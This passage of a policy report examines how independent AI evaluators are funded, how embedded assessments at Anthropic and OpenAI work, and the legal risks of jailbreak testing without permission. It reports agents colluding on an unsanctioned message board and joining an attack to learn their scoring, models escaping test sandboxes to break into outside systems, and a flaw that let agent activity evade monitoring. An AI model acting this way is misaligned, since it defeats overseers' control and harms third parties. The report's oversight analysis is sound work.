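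A donor who fears catastrophe might reward alarming findings, much as a developer might reward comforting ones. Donors can also influence what evaluators study. Kalkar and colleagues worry that one ideological camp will steer independent evaluation toward catastrophic risks and away from everyday harms.

A defender of donations can reply that donors usually have less power over a finding than developers do, because donors do not control access to the model. If an evaluator exaggerates a danger, the developer has a strong incentive to respond and can use its own data to do so. Outsiders who suspect that a report understates a danger usually lack the access to prove it, so errors that favor the developer are more likely to go uncorrected.

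The reply is weaker for the choice of subject, because nobody can correct a test that was never run. More funders with different priorities would help, and the ICML paper recommends a wider funder base. The reply also fails if the donor owns shares in the developer, since the donor may then want a comforting result too.

Kalkar and colleagues concede that disclosure and recusal work better for financial conflicts than for ideological ones, and they leave ideological conflicts to further research. In the meantime, they want evaluators to make their value judgments explicit and keep a record linking each finding to its evidence. They also think lawmakers, not evaluators, should decide which risks require an independent check.

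### Public money, pooled levies and assigned evaluators

Public funding frees evaluators from developers and donors, but it makes them depend on the government of the day. Britain's AISI has published critical findings, while the US government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models. A levy on developers could fund this work without taxpayers' money, as long as the companies did not also choose the evaluators.

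| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | The evaluator hopes for repeat work |
| Donations | Usually the evaluator and developer, by agreement | A few donors can set priorities, and the developer controls access |
| Public budget | The government | Politicians can cut funding or stop publication |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Companies can stop contributing |
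| Mandatory industry fund | An independent committee | It needs new laws and institutions |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each top company at mid-2025 spending levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million, so even the smaller amount would pay for about ten. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those assigned to each company. A developer that rents its computing power might contribute little, because it may have little capital spending of its own.

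Other industries have tried similar arrangements. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years, to pay for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply dismiss them. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. The US Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the EPA and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and a separate one reviews the results.

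Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund in advance, with fees that depend on the size and difficulty of the work. An independent committee would assign evaluators based on their plans, expertise and conflicts of interest, and would compare prices only among those who met the requirements. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as the work reached agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Evaluators would not sell advice to the companies they evaluated. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

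The plan adapts most of what worked in Gujarat. It replaces the lottery with a committee, which makes more sense when evaluators have different skills. However, companies might lobby the committee. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. An oversight body would inspect randomly selected evaluations, and good work would improve an evaluator's chance of future assignments. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from guaranteed funding, but the Gujarat results support the basic design.

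The main precedent cited for assigned audits is only partial. US public companies pay mandatory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's financial regulator comes closer, because it can order a review of a firm, appoint the reviewer and charge the firm for it. An AI regulator with that power could order a special evaluation after a serious incident without first building a complete system of assigned audits.

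Most of the bodies in the plan do not yet exist, and Illinois lawmakers have gone ahead without them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to retain its own independent auditor every year.

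## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outside evaluators work inside their companies. In these embedded assessments, evaluators use the developer's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first in March. By the end of November, METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were working with Anthropic, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had agreements with OpenAI. The agreements differ a good deal, especially in how much evaluators may see and publish.

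### What a test of the finished model misses

A developer may use a new model internally long before releasing it to the public, to write code, run experiments and monitor or train other models. A model that worked against its developer could do serious harm at that stage. Apollo Research's examples are a model that starts running itself inside the company without permission and one that tampers with its successor. An evaluator who receives the finished model shortly before its release is too late to prevent either.

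Risk also depends on how the company handles its models. Its monitoring may not cover everywhere agents work, or its staff may respond badly to a warning, and tests of the model itself would not reveal either problem.

The Hugging Face attack is the best-known incident to come out of a developer's internal testing, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mostly by researchers at the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes several others. In three cases, Anthropic models undergoing hacking tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic did not notice at first. A model at Meta reportedly compromised another company in a similar way.

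Evaluators can examine some of these risks without being based at an AI company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside each company.

The GovAI researchers see several advantages in placing evaluators on site. A developer's internal environment changes constantly, so remote evaluators working in a copy of it could not easily tell whether the copy still matched. Remote access also means sending credentials over the internet, where an attacker might steal them. On site, evaluators can follow up unexpected results more quickly and compare what the company tells them with what they see. Employees may also mention concerns in conversation that they have not raised with management.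 Much of the benefit, though, comes from deeper access, which a developer could in theory give to remote evaluators too.

### The first two assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was a flaw in how Anthropic's systems classified agents' activity, which could make some of that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access is valuable, since an evaluator who queried Claude through an API would never have encountered the monitoring system.

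The exercise was a pilot and covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring. One person found several flaws in three weeks but had no way to tell how many were left.

The second assessment investigated the Hugging Face attack. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

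According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun it to test their explanation of its behavior. They also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site did help them notice and fill some of the gaps. They asked OpenAI's staff how the company had assembled the datasets, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited.

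OpenAI has said that the incident "temporarily slowed model development" and was very costly. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to let evaluators look for weaknesses before an incident, even if some of the findings embarrass it.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei thought this was the key to verifying any future agreement to slow AI development, and said Anthropic was committing to it without waiting for others.

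On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit to providing it.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access, for example by having an outside firm test a model through an API.

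On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with such companies, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
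2. Each company takes in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
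4. The company may not retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding is safe if they publish them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The company can make exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

Some of the signatories, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, lead organizations that could do this work, so they stand to benefit from demand for embedded evaluators. But the conditions would also make their work harder to discredit.

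According to a Reuters investigation summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the two companies sought more control over what evaluators could publish than the Forum wanted them to have. The talks ran until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

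### What METR can do at Anthropic

On October 15, two days after that summary appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic has provided equipment and workspace for six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) gives more of the terms. METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally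 privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any of them will get the same terms as METR. Accenture advises businesses on adopting AI, so whether it meets the Forum's first condition depends on what other business it does with Anthropic and its competitors.

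Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and they can order it to change its practices. METR has some influence because it can publish its findings and draw attention to what Anthropic removed, but only as long as Anthropic continues the arrangement.

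### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most public detail. A dash means a point is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
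| Staff | Six | Six | –, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
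| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can criticize redactions publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
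| Unreleased models | Some data, but no unrestricted access for the November report | Access to selected models | Access to at least one, but no published results about internal-only models |
| Escalation of disputes | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to get around the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of work, and OpenAI has turned them into four claims for Apollo to check:

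- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to test than a general statement that a model is safe. A single clear counterexample would refute the third claim. But if Apollo finds none, the claim could still be false, especially if Apollo has access to only part of the model's internal use.

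Transluce's task is to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

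METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. METR will search for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine intermediate versions of the model and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides have reached only a preliminary agreement on it.

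Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the least useful of the four as a public check on OpenAI's claims.

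These assessments have quickly become larger. METR's first pilot at Anthropic took three person-weeks, while Apollo's at OpenAI will take roughly 100 if all six people work full time. But few organizations can do this kind of assessment, and evaluators who spend four months inside OpenAI are not testing other companies' models during that time.

### METR's report on AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of its closer access to Anthropic. The evaluators tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work on new models. If models help build stronger models, the company may have less time to find and fix problems with each one.

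METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

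The result depends heavily on the method. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The first explanation would mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

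METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to more complex work. It is easy to lose some of these qualifications in a summary. An Associated Press story, which ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

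Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The missing evidence matters more because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

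Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from this report. In October, two months after the assessment began, it announced much narrower categories of information that it could redact. METR's next reports should show whether Anthropic redacts less of the evidence under the narrower terms.

METR's review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report is a clearer example of what inside access can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied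 a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement fairly summarized its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which an outsider with only the public report could not have known. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from the review and evidently let this criticism stand.

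### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics argue that OpenAI's program falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations really seemed able to talk to employees. She also said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

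The restrictions on conversation may matter more than they first appear to. An evaluator who can read only the documents OpenAI selects needs employees to point out what is missing. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who lacks prior approval and wants to raise a concern must expect OpenAI to hear about it before any substantive discussion. That could easily discourage the people with the most to tell.

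OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get official statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

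This is a reasonable defense of the program as a pilot, since even Anthropic started with one person for three weeks, but it does not show that OpenAI has done what Altman promised. Even if there is no settled standard, the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR access much closer to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the evaluators OpenAI chose, but he notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that the program satisfies the Accord and hopes it will lead to the fuller access Altman described.

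### Whether OpenAI can veto findings

The published terms do not give OpenAI a general veto over Apollo's or Transluce's findings. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. These terms are better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

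OpenAI can still keep some findings from the public. Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived people far more often than the released ones, its public report could describe only the released models. The complete version would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would know. The public would have to wait for OpenAI to release the model or disclose the result.

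Similarly, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that the company had ignored a warning and no document recorded this, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, so it is not unreasonable, but it also gives the company control over evidence that may exist only in people's memories.

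If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take its objection to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which is supposed to be independent of management. Nobody outside OpenAI's structure has the final word. Transluce's best protection is probably its right to tell readers that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, because such a notice might look worse for OpenAI than the redacted finding.

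### How the pilots compare with GovAI's recommendations

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers begin hosting embedded assessments now. The paper focuses on the risks of using AI inside the company, and recommends that evaluators check, at least, how well the developer monitors its agents, whether the agents can get around its security controls, and whether its models stay aligned throughout training and use. The table compares the main recommendations with the terms announced so far.

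| GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Cover monitoring, security controls and alignment | Probably, since METR can assess risks, incidents and practices in general | Partly; mostly alignment and monitoring |
| Same access as employees who assess similar risks | Largely, by Anthropic's account | No |
| Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Continuous | No; Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths |
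| Detailed public reports at least every three months | METR will publish, but its schedule is unclear | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| Narrow redaction, with evaluators saying whether it affects their conclusions | Yes, under the October terms | Partly; broader redaction, but Apollo and Transluce can explain its effects |
| Serious concerns go to the board or a similar body | – | Yes for Transluce |

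Anthropic's arrangement comes closer on most points. Part of its advantage has yet to be shown in practice, however, because the one major report so far came out under the older and broader redaction right. One strength of OpenAI's pilots is that Transluce plans to publish every request OpenAI refuses, which would make it harder for the company to restrict access quietly. The GovAI researchers go further and ask that evaluators receive whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

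They also want each developer to make a senior employee formally responsible for reviewing the findings. The developer would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it accepts, with a plan for carrying them out. Neither Anthropic's terms with METR nor OpenAI's with Apollo and Transluce, as described above, include such a duty. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about AI development.

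To reassure developers that worry about their reputations, the paper suggests that an exit clause could let them withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. This would undermine the paper's other proposals, because a developer could read a damaging draft and then leave, which would give it the veto that OpenAI's published terms avoid. If developers need a way out, a better clause would let them end future access while the evaluators keep the right to publish what they have already found.

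The worry behind the exit clause is still real. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in may suffer for findings that a developer without them doesn't have to explain. The GovAI researchers fear that this could discourage companies from taking part or offering deep access. They suggest that serious problems should eventually go to a government body when the company's own oversight fails to deal with them.

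## The legal and account risks of testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model without asking the developer, but opening an account means agreeing to a contract the developer wrote. Suppose a university researcher wants to check a system card's claim that known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) work less than 1% of the time. She pays for a subscription, collects a few hundred jailbreaks from published papers and writes a script to try them one after another.

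### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, prohibit both the script and the jailbreaks in this plan. Users may not extract output "automatically or programmatically" or bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Switching to the API might make the script permissible but not the jailbreaks, because the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for business customers also banned bypassing safeguards.

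Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on the tracking site ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) was narrower and banned users from bypassing restrictions to make the model produce harmful output. The current version bans intentionally bypassing or interfering with guardrails, and gives harmful output as one example.

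Other developers have similar rules. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, published on xAI's website, lets only official red teams and people with its written consent circumvent safeguards. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans getting around safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Google allows exceptions for some academic and journalistic uses, as it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but a researcher who relies on an exception risks Google interpreting it more narrowly than she did.

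Some research breaches the terms without any jailbreak. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. OpenAI required its review and approval for any national security use, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior created uncertainty for psychologists, whose experiments often involve deceiving participants. A study of how well a chatbot can manipulate people might fall under the same ban.

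Davidson and colleagues also found it hard to work out which of Google's policies applied to which product. Terms change at irregular intervals, so a project that complied when it won its funding may break them a year later.

These bans have a legitimate purpose, because a developer that let anyone jailbreak its model in the name of research would give criminals an easy excuse. But under most of the terms, researchers need permission from the company whose claim they want to check.

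### How a developer suspends an account

Developers enforce these rules partly with software. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google uses automated classifiers to detect suspected abuse by cloud customers and may then log a customer's prompts to investigate. It notifies users when it confirms a violation. Anthropic also monitors use. In 2024 it said it might suspend users if it learned that they had violated its policy, but it now says it may do so if it suspects they may have.

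A classifier has access to a researcher's prompts but not to her reasons for sending them. Three hundred jailbreaks in an afternoon look much the same whether they come from a university or from someone planning an attack. A careful test may look worse than a casual attempt at misuse because it repeats each trick many times.

If a developer suspends a researcher's account partway through testing, she can be left with too little data to check the developer's claims. Suppose the developer claims that jailbreaks work less than 1% of the time. To confirm this with 95% confidence, she needs about 300 independent attempts without a single success. If she is suspended after 60 unsuccessful attempts, she can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 5%. The claim could be true, but the actual rate could also be several times higher.

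She can appeal to OpenAI's support team, but OpenAI may suspend an account even if she hasn't breached its terms, if it determines that the use could cause risk or harm to the company, its users or anyone else. Anthropic's policy bars her from opening a new account to get around a ban, and bars colleagues from lending her one. Anthropic offers verification programs that adjust the safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These may suit a biologist with a legitimate question that the filters block, but they are less useful to someone testing the safeguards.

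The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In January 2024, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce close copies of frames from well-known films, sometimes from prompts that did not name the film. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

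Southen is a co-author of that paper, so the account is partly his own. He was also studying copyright, and his findings could be used against Midjourney in court. A company might react less sharply to a report about biased answers. Midjourney updated its terms to include penalties for this kind of research, and told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

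### How many researchers this deters

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public interest research, though Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can judge whether those suspensions were reasonable.

Longpre and colleagues draw their evidence of wider deterrence from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. Researchers described waiting for someone else to try a method first, choosing milder topics than they would have liked, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who had already decided against such work. It therefore probably misses some deterrence. But they were also arguing for legal protection, so they had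 an interest in showing that researchers needed it.

Researchers' choice of models is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama 2, which people could download and test on their own computers without an account to lose. But downloadable models are also cheaper and easier to examine. The other common choice was OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms banned the work, but the company was often lax in enforcing them. Academics published dozens of papers on jailbreaks in 2023 and early 2024, so the terms did not stop the research.

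Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that companies often block safety research through their terms or through suspensions. However, it is a policy brief by six of the same researchers about the same study, and it adds little new evidence. There is good reason to think that some research is deterred, since several developers have suspended researchers and reserve the right to do it again. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Deterrence lowers the chance that someone checks, which is part of the earlier condition for when withholding a bad result is advantageous.

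### Breach of contract

If a developer wanted to go further than a suspension, the simplest claim would be that the researcher broke her contract. Under OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States, most disputes go to private arbitration, but OpenAI can still ask a court for an order to stop unauthorized use. If OpenAI were in the wrong, the terms would limit its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the researcher paid in the previous 12 months. If the account belongs to an organization, such as a small nonprofit, it may have to cover OpenAI's costs when somebody else sues over how the organization used the service.

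To win substantial damages, a developer would normally have to prove that the breach itself caused a loss, and a few hundred unwanted prompts cost it very little. Harm to its reputation is more likely, but damages for that are harder to recover through a contract claim. Longpre and colleagues describe account suspensions, not lawsuits by developers against safety researchers. Their closest example to such a lawsuit is OpenAI's response to a copyright infringement suit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI argued that the claims should be dismissed because the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

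Conduct that does not violate computer-crime law can still breach a contract. The data company hiQ Labs collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that this probably did not violate the main US hacking law. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

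That hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access and obtain information. A company can also sue under it, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. For decades, people worried that breaking a website's terms might make access "unauthorized" and so turn a breach of contract into a crime.

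In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academic researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to rule that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech. The judge concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so he did not decide the free speech question. He dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had a prosecution to fear.

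The decision was a practical victory for the researchers, but it came from a single trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. It also left the constitutional question open and did not protect the researchers from breach-of-contract claims.

The Supreme Court interpreted the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

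A footnote left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a rule in a contract is enough. For AI, it is also unclear whether a safety filter is a gate at all. The researcher has permission to send prompts, and the model generates its answer in response, so a successful jailbreak does not obviously give access to a forbidden file. But a court might see a filter designed to block certain answers as a technical barrier. Longpre and colleagues note that applying the Act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

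The researcher's legal position gets worse if she continues after the developer tells her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the Act. But the court found that Power Ventures had acted without authorization when it ignored a letter revoking its permission and worked around a technical block. Opening a second account after a ban looks similar to what the company did.

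In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the information primarily to improve security or safety. The policy also says prosecutors should not bring cases based only on certain breaches of terms, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites.

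This makes a federal prosecution for careful research unlikely, but the department can change its policy, and companies and state prosecutors don't have to follow it. The definition also fits much AI testing poorly. It is less clear that showing a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice counts as finding a security flaw than that breaking into a developer's database does.

### Copyright law and the request for an exemption

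Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress wrote it to fight piracy, but copyright also protects software, so the section has long worried security researchers. Companies can sue under it, and willful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. Because a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the exemption generally wouldn't cover a researcher who tests it without the developer's authorization.

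In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters later asked for it to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI systems more broadly, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section backed protection for good-faith research into harmful AI outputs. The Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024.

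The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' control of their services, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. A company could still close an account or enforce its terms. She also doubted that some of the techniques, such as prompts that get around a model's guardrails, legally counted as circumvention.

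Researchers can take some comfort from this reasoning, because a developer that sued over an ordinary jailbreak would have to explain why the Register was wrong. But her view does not bind courts or cover every method of testing. The 2024 exemptions last three years, so the next decision is due in October 2027. To succeed then, supporters would need examples of research that section 1201 itself had prevented.

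The table applies the three kinds of law to choices a researcher might make. The entries are rough estimates, since few courts have considered AI testing.

| Action | Terms of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
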